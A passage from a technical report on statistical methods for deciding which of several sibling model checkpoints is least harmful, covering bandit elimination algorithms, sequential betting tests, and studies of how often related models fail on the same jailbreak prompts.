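This information consists of upper limits on one arm's expected reward, given the outcome of another. Suppose a harmless response scores 1, and a developer knows from past tests that checkpoint B is harmless on at most 60% of the prompts where checkpoint A is harmless, and on at most 30% of the others. If A is harmless on 90% of prompts, then B is harmless on at most 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%, so the developer can rule out B without testing it further.

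C-LUCB, the algorithm that Gupta and colleagues built on this idea, divides the arms into two groups. An arm is non-competitive if results from the best arm are enough to show it is worse than the second-best arm. Non-competitive arms need only a limited number of pulls, however small the developer makes δ. The other arms, of which there are always at least two, each need a number of pulls that grows with log(1/δ), as usual.

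This approach suits arms that differ a lot, such as film genres or advertisements for different audiences, better than it suits sibling checkpoints. To rule out a sibling that is one percentage point more harmful than the best, the developer would need prior limits accurate to within a percentage point, which are about as hard to obtain as the answer itself. If the limits are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the limits could come from a pilot survey in which people respond to every option. For a developer, this would mean giving the same prompts to every checkpoint, and Pairwise-BAI can use those results directly.

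### What the guarantee costs for two checkpoints

The elimination rule gives an estimate of when Pairwise-BAI would stop. If the observed harm rates and variance equal their true values, the algorithm stops once the gap exceeds the sum of the two allowances. For the common-harm pair, the gap is 0.1, and the stopping point is the round at which

(3/2) α √(2V) + 9α² = 0.1

With independent failures, V is 0.37 and the solution is α ≈ 0.056. Since α depends on t, this gives t ≈ 7,350. A single run would stop roughly 10% earlier or later by chance.

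The table compares these results with an ordinary fixed-size test, in which the developer chooses the number of prompts in advance. The test has a 5% chance of declaring one particular checkpoint more harmful when it is not, and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 percentage points. By the normal approximation, this takes about 6.18 × V / gap² prompts.

| | Independent failures | Correlation 0.5 | Nested failures (correlation 0.76) |
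|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 0.37 | 0.187 | 0.09 |
| Rounds for Pairwise-BAI | about 7,350 | about 5,060 | about 3,750 |
| Prompts for the fixed-size test | 229 | 115 | 56 |

Pairwise-BAI needs 32 to 67 times as many prompts as the fixed-size test. At $1.84 a pull, comparing the two checkpoints with independent failures would cost about $27,000 with Pairwise-BAI and about $840 with the fixed-size test.

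Part of this difference comes from Pairwise-BAI's stronger guarantee. The developer has to choose the size of the ordinary test before knowing the gap. If the gap is smaller than expected, the test will probably be inconclusive, and even if the guess is right, the test fails to detect the gap one time in five. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding more prompts and testing again invalidates the stated error rate. Pairwise-BAI adjusts to the gap without the developer having to predict it. If the more harmful checkpoint had a rate of 40% instead of 30%, the algorithm would stop after about 2,400 rounds.

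The fixed-size figures also rely on an approximation that becomes less accurate when few prompts are discordant. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes an exact version of McNemar's test, which treats the discordant prompts as fair coin flips. With nested failures, the developer needs five discordant prompts, because five fair coins all land on a given side about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of seeing at least five requires 66 prompts, compared with the 56 in the table.

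Most of the difference, however, arises because the algorithm is conservative. At round 7,350, the gap between the checkpoints is 14 times its standard error, while the fixed-size test is designed for a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The algorithm divides δ among all rounds and pairs, so each comparison at that stage has an error probability of about one in nine billion. The constants in the two allowances make the algorithm more conservative still. Even if one checkpoint failed on every prompt and the other on none, Pairwise-BAI could not stop before about round 135.

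The same constants reduce the saving from correlation. Moving from independent to nested failures cuts the fixed-size test to a quarter of its length but only halves the number of rounds for Pairwise-BAI. The difference comes from the small-sample allowance, which makes up 28% of the required margin when failures are independent and 52% when they are nested. Without the allowance, moving from independent to nested failures would cut the number of rounds from about 3,570 to about 740, a factor of nearly five, but the proof would no longer hold.

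For the rare-harm pair, Pairwise-BAI would take about 78,500 rounds with independent failures and 47,800 with nested ones. Nested failures give the best possible correlation and would save almost 40%, but the comparison would still cost about $176,000.

### A tighter test based on discordant prompts

A better statistical test can reduce these numbers while still letting the developer stop at any time. When Gupta and colleagues looked for the best-rated of 18 film genres, one standard elimination algorithm took about 577,000 samples with an older confidence bound and 82,500 with a newer one. For yes/no outcomes on shared prompts, a test that works like a series of bets can reduce the numbers further.

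To check the claim that checkpoint A is no more harmful than checkpoint B, the developer can imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fraction λ of their current money against the claim on every prompt. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ if only A responds harmfully and by 1 − λ if only B does. It stays the same if the checkpoints agree, so the test depends only on discordant prompts.

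If the claim is true, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the tester can therefore reject the claim as soon as the money reaches that amount, whatever the rule for stopping. At δ = 5%, the developer eliminates A once the gambler has $20.

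A second gambler bets in the same way against the claim that B is no more harmful than A. If one checkpoint is safer, only one of the two gamblers can cause the developer to eliminate it, so the chance of a wrong choice stays at 5%. The developer doesn't have to divide δ among the rounds, because Ville's inequality covers all of them.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test to compare programs that control robots, whose trials take physical equipment and staff time. Its method, N-SCORE, adjusts the size of the bet as results come in. It also accepts scores between 0 and 1, so a developer could use it with a judge that grades how harmful a response is.

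The best size for the bet depends on how discordant prompts divide between the checkpoints. If A alone fails with probability b and B alone with probability c, the gambler's money grows fastest, on average, at λ = (b − c)/(b + c). For a fixed λ, the test is a version of an older method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), a book on this family of tests, covers Wald's method. The developer doesn't know b and c, but can divide the initial $1 evenly among all values of λ between 0 and 1 and add up the results.

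When failures are nested, every discordant prompt counts against A, and after n of them the gambler has (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1) dollars. That is about $18 after six and $32 after seven, so the developer eliminates A at the seventh. For the common-harm pair, one prompt in ten is discordant, so eliminating A takes 70 prompts on average.

The next table extends the comparison to both pairs at δ = 5%. The figures for independent failures again assume that observed rates equal the true rates.

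| | Pairwise-BAI | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Common-harm pair, independent failures | about 7,350 | about 340 |
| Common-harm pair, nested failures | about 3,750 | about 70 |
| Rare-harm pair, independent failures | about 78,500 | about 2,500 |
| Rare-harm pair, nested failures | about 47,800 | about 700 |

The betting test needs far fewer prompts and still benefits from correlation. Nested failures cut the number of prompts it needs by a factor of almost five for the common-harm pair and about three and a half for the rare-harm pair. The test takes more prompts than the earlier estimates of 110 and 880 for independent failures, because those estimates left out constants and the extra prompts needed when the gap is unknown.

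Snyder and Hancock's group designed STEP, a sequential test for comparing two yes/no success rates that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. But STEP keeps only the number of trials and each checkpoint's total successes, so it ignores the pairing and can't benefit when two checkpoints fail on the same prompts.

With more than two checkpoints, the developer can run a betting test for every pair inside the same elimination procedure. The safest checkpoint could then be wrongly eliminated in any of K − 1 comparisons, so each gambler must reach (K − 1)/δ dollars. For five checkpoints at δ = 5%, the threshold rises from $20 to $80. Reaching it takes about a third more prompts for the common-harm pair with independent failures. A checkpoint can still be eliminated by another that is not the safest. The limit on the total number of pulls doesn't carry over automatically,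 because Saad and colleagues proved it for their own elimination rule.

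## Do checkpoints from one base model fail on the same prompts?

Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, having compared 150 small language models prompt by prompt. Checkpoints from the same base model failed on nearly the same prompts when their fine-tuning differed only in the order of the training examples. When they learned to refuse from different data, their failures overlapped much less. This overlap was even smaller than the overlap between models that had different base models but the same safety data.

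### How the study measured overlap

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models pretrained on 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text. For each recipe, the collection includes three models with one billion parameters that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. The researchers fine-tuned each of these 75 models twice on the same data, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Only the order of the examples changed between the two runs, so the 150 resulting models form 75 pairs of siblings.

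Every model answered the same 3,212 prompts 20 times each. The prompts were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. A judge model called WildGuard classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the share of non-refusals is the model's failure rate on that prompt. For each pair of models, the researchers then calculated the correlation between their failure rates across the prompts. This prompt-level correlation is high when the prompts one model fails on most often are also the ones the other fails on most often.

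Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If a model fails on a prompt half the time, one set of 20 responses might contain 8 failures and the next set 12. Because of this noise, even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1. The researchers therefore apply a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

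A model's reliability is the correlation we would expect between its measured failure rates and those from a second set of 20 responses. To estimate it, the researchers correlate the failure rates from the model's odd-numbered responses with those from its even-numbered ones, then adjust the result upward because each half has only 10 responses. In one group of twelve models, siblings had a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984.

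The study includes a good test of this correction. The researchers retrained the same twelve models with the same base models and order of examples, changing only how the computation was divided among processors. The corrected correlation between each model and its near-copy averaged 0.9999. The slightly lower figure for siblings therefore seems to be a real effect of reordering the examples.

### How much shared ancestry adds

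The table compares pairs of models by how much of their training they share. The middle column shows what percentage of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten also broke the other that often. The last column is explained below.

| What the two models share | Prompt-level correlation | Reliable failures that carry over | Correlation without general difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
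| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.946 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.365 |

Siblings had the highest average correlation in all 25 recipes. Every pair of siblings had a correlation of at least 0.966, and no pair without a common base model had one above 0.863. Siblings almost never gave opposite results. In about 240,000 comparisons, only one prompt broke one sibling at least nine times in ten and the other at most one time in ten. Between models from different recipes, this happened on about four prompts in a thousand.

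Checkpoints from one base model have a correlation of 0.984, but models without a common base model already have a correlation of about 0.8, so most of the correlation doesn't depend on shared ancestry. Sharing a base model adds 0.173 compared with separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.205 compared with runs on different data. The difference is smaller for harmful requests without a jailbreak, where checkpoints from one base model have a correlation of 0.990 and separate runs on the same data have 0.890.

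Unrelated models overlap this much partly because some prompts are hard for all of them. Nearly all the models refuse the most blatant requests and fail against the strongest jailbreaks. To remove this general difficulty, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. For each model, they estimated how well each template works and how hard each request is to refuse, then subtracted both effects from the failure rates. The remainder measures how much better or worse a particular combination works than those two effects predict. Siblings still have a correlation of 0.946 on this remainder, while the correlation for unrelated models falls by about half (last column of the table).

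The effect of a 0.2 increase in correlation depends on what the developer can measure. If the developer could observe failure probabilities directly, and both checkpoints had the same variance, testing them on the same prompts would reduce the number of evaluations by a factor of 4.5 at a correlation of 0.779 and by about 60 at 0.984. But single responses are partly random, so their correlation is lower and the real difference between the two cases is much smaller.

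Studies of other models also find a lot of overlap between unrelated models, but they disagree about how much a common origin adds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture. One Llama model that handles images and the text-only model it was probably built on chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. But when *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities, errors had a correlation of roughly 0.65 between models, and this was not detectably higher for models from the same family.

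Mishra and colleagues found 43 prompts, out of about 6,000, that drew harmful responses from all three Gemma models they tested and from no model of another family. If the three models failed independently, only about one prompt would draw harmful responses from all three. The Gemma models share training data and methods, though not a base model.

### Same seeds, human labels and smaller models

Siblings might resemble each other because they share a random seed in pretraining or because they share the trained weights. To find out, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same order of text. Tiny rounding differences between processors made the new runs diverge from the first step. After fine-tuning, models from different runs of this seed had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for runs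 with different seeds than to the 0.985 for siblings. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, made no detectable difference. A developer who retrains a base model from the same seed should therefore not expect fine-tunes of the old and new versions to fail together as siblings do.

The judge could also have inflated the result, because siblings often write almost the same response and the judge may make the same mistake on both. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each response or how the judge had scored it. With three responses per prompt and no noise correction, the human labels gave a correlation of 0.635 for siblings and 0.479 for models from separate runs. The judge's labels gave 0.773 and 0.570 for the same responses.

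The advantage of siblings is 0.156 with human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with the judge's labels. The advantage seems real, but the sample is too small to rule out that the judge's labels overstate it considerably.

The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models from one data recipe.

| Parameters | Siblings | Separate runs, same data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
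| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The correlation between siblings is about the same at all three model sizes. The advantage over separate runs is smallest for the largest models, but three sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep shrinking in models hundreds of times larger.

These models also fail far more often than the best commercial ones. They complied with more than a quarter of the jailbreak attempts, even after correction for the judge's overcounting of failures. The study therefore doesn't show how closely siblings' failures match when each fails on only 1% or 2% of prompts.

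### How often a model fails

Two checkpoints from one base model can fail on the same prompts and still differ in overall safety. If one fails twice as often as the other on every prompt, the correlation between their per-prompt failure rates is 1, but its overall harm rate is twice as high.

Pretraining data has a much larger effect on how often a model fails than on which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance between models in overall failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe, and 19% to the fine-tuning seed, which sets the order of the examples.

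The exact shares are uncertain. With a different judge model, the split becomes 23%, 49% and 28%, and the base model becomes the largest factor. Siblings of this kind share a data recipe and a base model, so under either judge only the smaller effect of the fine-tuning seed can make one safer than the other. Their harm rates will often be close, and close rates take many evaluations to tell apart.

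Changing the fine-tuning data can have a much larger effect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless data. With Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, compliance with harmful requests rose in all 21 fine-tunes that used a common lightweight method, by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for narrower tasks mostly changed compliance by a few points. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

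### Siblings with different fine-tuning data

The correlation of 0.984 applies to sibling checkpoints trained on the same examples in a different order. A developer choosing between checkpoints has usually changed something more important, such as the data, the training objective or the settings. Chang and colleagues test one such change in an appendix, and the correlation falls sharply.

The researchers took the three base models from one data recipe and replaced the safety examples in the first stage of fine-tuning. Safety examples made up 110,800 of the roughly 866,000 examples in that stage, or 13%. The replacements came from other public safety datasets and included the same number of refusals of harmful prompts. Everything else stayed the same, including a second stage that trains the model to prefer some responses over others.

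The next table gives the prompt-level correlations for all 3,212 prompts and for each of the two collections they come from. "Separate base models" here means separate pretraining runs on the same data.

| | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, same safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Separate base models, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
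| Same base model, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Separate base models, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data lowered the correlation between siblings from 0.985 to 0.558. The researchers had predicted that it would stay above 0.811, the average for separate runs with the same safety data. After this result, they limited their main conclusion to models with the same fine-tuning.

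The table also shows that prompts that are hard for every model explain less of the correlation between unrelated models than the main comparison suggests. All 150 models in that comparison learned to refuse from the same examples, which made their failures more alike. Without shared safety data, models from separate runs have a correlation of only 0.470. Sharing a base model adds 0.088, about half of what it adds when the safety data is the same.

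Nearly all of the fall in correlation comes from the WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data contained almost 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set, which resemble its test prompts, and the replacement data contained none. On the HarmBench jailbreaks, siblings with different safety data still had a correlation of 0.821, slightly higher than the correlation between separate base models with the same safety data. This suggests that siblings diverge most on prompts similar to the examples that only one of them was trained on. Developers often try to fix a known weakness by adding examples of it, so their candidates may differ most on the prompts the developers most want to test.

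Models still resemble their base model somewhat after the safety data changes. Using results from all the prompts, the researchers could match each of twelve models with the new safety data to its own base model among 75. But the margins were thin. The measured correlation averaged 0.530 with the right base model and 0.501 with the most correlated wrong one. With only 50 random prompts, the match was right 14% of the time, compared with 98% for siblings with the same safety data.

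The new safety data also cut the average failure rate from 49% to 25%, by the judge's labels. If these rates were exact, a developer would need only about 23 prompts to tell two such checkpoints apart at δ = 5%, even if their outcomes were independent. The correlation here is low, but the gap is so large that the developer hardly needs a higher one. Shared prompts would help more in comparing two fine-tunes that use different data but have similar harm rates. The experiment doesn't include such a pair.

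The result comes from a single replacement dataset. The researchers repeated the change on base models from two more data recipes and found similar correlations (0.553 and 0.578), but both recipes mix in data from the first. A smaller change to the safety data might lower the correlation much less.

Other research on fine-tunes gives only indirect evidence about overlap in their failures. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks discovered on a pretrained model work better on its own fine-tunes than attacks discovered on unrelated models do. This is consistent with siblings inheriting some weaknesses, but it doesn't measure the correlation between two fine-tunes. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared the safety of fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small part of a model, across eleven hazard categories. Some categories were much more fragile than others,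 and the method and the base model mattered more than the training settings. Siblings that differ only in settings may therefore stay more alike than siblings made with different methods, although siblings with similar scores in a category can still fail on different prompts.

Even small differences can grow during fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took branches of one pretraining run that differed only in about the last 1% of their training and fine-tuned them identically. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches' refusal behaviour was similar after the first stage of fine-tuning but differed after further identical training.

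Apart from the safety-data experiment, no published study seems to report prompt-level correlations between siblings with different fine-tuning data, objectives or settings, though some may exist. The two figures for siblings, 0.984 and 0.558, are therefore only examples, and siblings trained with different objectives could have a correlation below 0.558.

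## How random responses weaken the correlation

Sibling checkpoints fine-tuned on the same examples in a different order have a prompt-level correlation of 0.984. But Pairwise-BAI uses single responses, which are partly random, so siblings with matching failure probabilities can still fail in different rounds.

Random responses weaken the correlation even between two exact copies of one checkpoint. Suppose each copy responds harmfully 40% of the time to half of the test prompts and never to the other half. Both copies have an overall harm rate of 20%, and their harm rates are perfectly correlated across prompts. On a risky prompt, both respond harmfully only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), while exactly one does so 48% of the time. Over the whole test set, exactly one responds harmfully on 24% of prompts. The variance of the difference between their results is therefore 0.24, against 0.32 if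 each copy had its own prompts, so sharing prompts saves only a quarter of the evaluations.

### Prompt variance and response variance

Let a be the probability that a checkpoint responds harmfully to a given prompt. The variance of its yes/no outcomes has two parts:

outcome variance = variance of a across prompts + average of a(1 − a)

The first part arises because some prompts are riskier than others, and the second because a checkpoint can respond differently each time to the same prompt. Miller described this split for language-model evaluations in 2024 and made an early argument for comparing models prompt by prompt.

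The prompt share is the first part divided by the total. For the two copies, it is 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25. The share is 1 if a checkpoint always does the same thing on a given prompt, and 0 if the checkpoint is equally likely to fail on every prompt. In an example from Miller, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share is one third.

If the two checkpoints generate their responses independently, the random parts of their outcomes are unrelated. All of the covariance then comes from the failure probabilities, which gives

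pull-level correlation = prompt-level correlation × √(prompt share of A × prompt share of B)

This reverses Spearman's noise correction, going from the true correlation to the one observed between single responses. It also means that if two sibling checkpoints have the same prompt share, their observed correlation can't exceed that share, however similar they are, because even two independent responses from one checkpoint to the same prompts have a correlation equal to its prompt share.

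When both outcomes have the same variance, by the earlier formula, the fraction of pulls saved equals the pull-level correlation. The table gives this saving for siblings (prompt-level correlation 0.984) and for models that share neither a base model nor a data recipe (0.779).

| Prompt share | Saving for siblings | Saving for unrelated models | Pulls siblings need, compared with unrelated models |
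|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 16% | 5% fewer |
| 0.5 | 49% | 39% | 17% fewer |
| 0.8 | 79% | 62% | 44% fewer |
| 1 | 98% | 78% | 93% fewer |

At a prompt share of 0.5, most of the saving comes from giving both checkpoints the same prompts. Shared ancestry adds about ten percentage points to the saving, and it helps much more only when responses are nearly deterministic. Even then, yes/no outcomes limit how high the correlation can be. When failures are rare, it can reach 0.984 only if the two harm rates are within about 3% of each other.

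Siblings with different safety data had a prompt-level correlation of 0.558 and would save 28% of the evaluations at a share of 0.5. The unrelated models, which shared their safety data, would save more.

One example in Miller's paper doesn't match these figures. For two models with a correlation of 0.5 and no response variance, it gives the reduction in variance as one third. The paper's own formula gives one half, which matches the figure here.

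### How large the prompt share is

Chang and colleagues don't report a prompt share, but an appendix gives the figures needed to work one out. For twelve models that answered each prompt 20 times, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability R of K responses to the prompt share s, which is the reliability of a single response:

R = K × s / (1 + (K − 1) × s)

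Solving for the prompt share gives s = R / (K − (K − 1) × R). With K = 20, s is between 0.42 and 0.50 for these models. An average of 20 responses can therefore be very reliable even though more than half of the variance in a single response is random.

If 0.46 is a typical share, testing on the same prompts would reduce the number of pulls by about 45% for siblings and 36% for unrelated models. These are reductions by factors of about 1.8 and 1.6, far below the 60 and 4.5 that would be possible if the developer could observe failure probabilities directly.

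The judge's mistakes also affect this estimate, because mislabelling every response to a prompt in the same way makes that prompt look consistently risky, which raises the share. In a sample of 100 prompts that two of the researchers labelled by hand, siblings had a correlation of 0.635 with three responses per prompt. If their true prompt-level correlation is still 0.984 under human labels, the share is about 0.38 and the saving is about 37%. These figures are rough because the sample was small.

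Tests of ability give similar results. Wang used millions of question-level results to compare more than 100,000 pairs of models on individual benchmarks. The rule reported earlier, that the variance of the difference is close to one model's own variance, implies a pull-level correlation of about 0.5. Wang explains the rule by assuming that two language models have the same chance of success on any given question, and that these chances follow a particular U-shaped distribution across questions, which makes the prompt share exactly 0.5.

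Wang also separates the variance of the difference into a part from questions and a part from random responses, and finds that the random part is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to responses. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the ratio was about one sixth. The same ratio for Chang and colleagues' models, calculated from a prompt share of 0.46, is 0.43 for unrelated models and 0.12 for siblings. In both studies, then, almost all the variance that remains after pairing two closely related models comes from random responses.

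However, Wang found that outcomes were close to independent on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing. All of Wang's data come from tests of whether an answer is correct, and harmful responses may behave differently, especially when they are rare.

When harm is rare, the prompt share is roughly the probability that a prompt that has just drawn a harmful response would draw another on a second try. A developer can estimate this by rerunning the prompts that drew harmful responses. The next table shows how much the prompt share matters for the rare-harm pair, with harm rates of 1% and 2%. In both columns, the second checkpoint is exactly twice as likely as the first to fail on each risky prompt, so the prompt-level correlation is 1.

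| | Risk concentrated on few prompts | Risk spread over many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts in the test set | 4% | 40% |
| Failure probabilities on a risky prompt | 25% and 50% | 2.5% and 5% |
| Pull-level correlation | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Prompts at δ = 5% | about 600 | about 870 |

With separate prompts for each checkpoint, the developer would need about 880 evaluations. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces that by about a third when the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, and by almost nothing when it is spread across many. An agent that misbehaves once in forty attempts on a wide range of tasks is like the second case, and even a close relationship between checkpoints would not make such failures coincide.

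### Repeating each prompt

Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the response noise. Let D be the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two checkpoints' failure probabilities, and R the sum of their response variances. With n prompts and K responses from each checkpoint to each prompt, the variance of the estimated gap is

(D + R/K) / n

Miller uses this expression in a formula for planning the size of an evaluation. The formula shows that repeating prompts doesn't help if every response costs the same and new prompts are free. For a fixed total of N = nK responses, the variance is (K × D + R) / N, which is smallest at K = 1, or one response per prompt. Repetition averages out only the randomness in responses, while new prompts also average out the differences between prompts.

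The calculation changes when prompts are the scarce resource. An expert may have to write each one, or an engineer may have to build a simulated office or computer network to test an agent. The following table is for a comparison that would need 1,000 prompts per checkpoint if each checkpoint had its own set of prompts, with an assumed prompt share of 0.46.

| Responses per prompt | Siblings: prompts | Siblings: pulls per checkpoint | Unrelated: prompts | Unrelated: pulls per checkpoint |
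|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 550 | 640 | 640 |
| 5 | 115 | 580 | 210 | 1,050 |
| 20 | 34 | 690 | 130 | 2,570 |

Sampling several responses per prompt works much better for models with shared ancestry. With five responses per prompt instead of one, siblings need about a fifth as many prompts and only 5% more pulls. Unrelated models need a third as many prompts but over 60% more pulls, because they differ in which prompts they fail on, and repeating the same prompts doesn't average out that difference.

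If a prompt costs C to create and one response from each checkpoint costs c in total, the cheapest number of repetitions per prompt is K = √( (R/D) × (C/c) ). With C = $20 for a test environment and c = $1.84, this gives about 20 responses per environment for siblings and 5 for unrelated models.

Wang compared the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering problems. With one attempt per problem, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, too little to be convincing. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints from each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, almost as much as using 2,500 problems, which would have raised it to about 3.8. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to 8, and that averaging over many responses reduces it further, to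 2 to 4 points.

A developer who repeats prompts has to average the responses to each prompt and treat the average as one result, which the betting test can use directly. Counting 20 responses to one prompt as 20 independent pulls would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The developer also shouldn't use too few prompts. A set of 34 may be enough to determine which sibling is safer on those kinds of request, but it could easily miss a whole category of harm.

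### Setting the temperature to zero

An evaluator could also try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature controls how the software uses those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each token with exactly the probability the model assigned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. A checkpoint should then give the same response to a prompt every time, and its prompt share would be 1.

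Testing at a temperature of zero, however, measures a different harm rate. Suppose a checkpoint's first word decides whether it complies or refuses. If checkpoint A has a 40% chance of complying with every harmful prompt, its harm rate is 40% at a temperature of 1 and zero at a temperature of zero, because refusal is always more likely. If checkpoint B has a 60% chance of complying with a fifth of the prompts and always refuses the rest, its harm rate is 12% at a temperature of 1 and 20% at zero. A developer who tests at zero would choose A, even though its harm rate is more than three times B's if the deployed model runs at a temperature of 1.

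Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason and partly because the total noise may not fall. In the example with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every probability into 0 or 1. The response variance disappears, but the prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Wang observed a similar result on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the noise came from the responses at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was similar.

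Setting the temperature to zero converts response variance into prompt variance. This can still help a paired comparison because siblings share much of their prompt variance, though less than 0.984 suggests. If one sibling complies with a prompt 48% of the time and the other 52%, that prompt adds almost nothing to the difference between their failure rates, but at a temperature of zero one sibling may always comply with it and the other never.

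Responses are still somewhat random at a temperature of zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests at several temperatures, five times at each. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. At zero, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge.

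The average rate of full compliance also changed with temperature and was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that responses at this setting may be less coherent rather than safer. Either way, a harm rate measured at one temperature is not a reliable substitute for the rate at another. If the developer plans to deploy at a temperature of zero, testing at zero is the right choice, and it also gives a higher prompt share.

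### Sharing the random numbers

A developer can also keep the randomness but make both checkpoints use the same random numbers. This applies the method of common random numbers, which Glasserman and Yao studied for simulations, to text. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out how to do it.

At each step, the software draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution. It adds each number to the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and picks the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Two checkpoints that use the same random numbers will pick the same token if their probabilities are identical, and usually will if their probabilities differ slightly.

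Each checkpoint's harm rate stays the same as with ordinary sampling, which is the main advantage over a temperature of zero. Only the relation between the two checkpoints' responses changes. For checkpoints with the same prompt share s, the pull-level correlation becomes

s × prompt-level correlation + (1 − s) × response-level correlation

where the response-level correlation measures how far the random parts of the two outcomes now move together. With independent sampling it is zero. For siblings with a prompt share of 0.46, a response-level correlation of 0.5 would raise the saving from 45% to 72%. For two exact copies it would be 1, and the copies would never disagree.

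The gain is as large as possible in the simplest case, where a response consists of one of two tokens. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that, in this case, the checkpoint more likely to pick the harmful token on a given prompt picks it whenever the other one does. For the rare-harm pair in the table above, failures would be fully nested whether the risk is concentrated or spread out, so the developer would need about 300 prompts in either case, instead of 600 or 870.

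Real responses are longer, and the measured savings vary. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. Sharing random numbers between the models took 40% fewer samples than independent sampling to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points. For the most similar models in the study, the reduction reached 75%. Both methods gave the two models the same questions, so these savings are in addition to those from shared prompts.

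Sharing random numbers saved few or no samples when the models differed more. Among pairs drawn from eight Qwen models, it reduced the samples needed by at least 10% in about 40% of pairs on the computer-science questions, 61% on school mathematics problems and 32% on programming problems. The models answered the first two tests with a single letter or number, while the programming problems required many tokens. Sharing random numbers may well save fewer samples when responses are longer, because once two texts diverge, the same random numbers no longer lead to the same words.

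The main uncertainty for safety testing is whether the correlation lasts through long outputs, since a response may run to hundreds of tokens and an agent's rollout to hundreds of thousands. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect the method to help with fine-tunes of one model, but they tested compressed copies and models of different sizes rather than sibling fine-tunes, and they measured correctness rather than harm. Refusal tests seem a promising place to try the method, because whether a checkpoint refuses often becomes clear in its first few words, before two siblings' texts have diverged much. For agents, the developer would also have to control any randomness in the environment.

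The method adds no computation, and siblings normally meet its main requirement, a shared token vocabulary. The developer must control the sampling software, which is easy for its own models, and use new random numbers for every prompt so that the rounds stay independent. Pairwise-BAI and the betting test then remain valid unchanged, and they benefit from any extra correlation.

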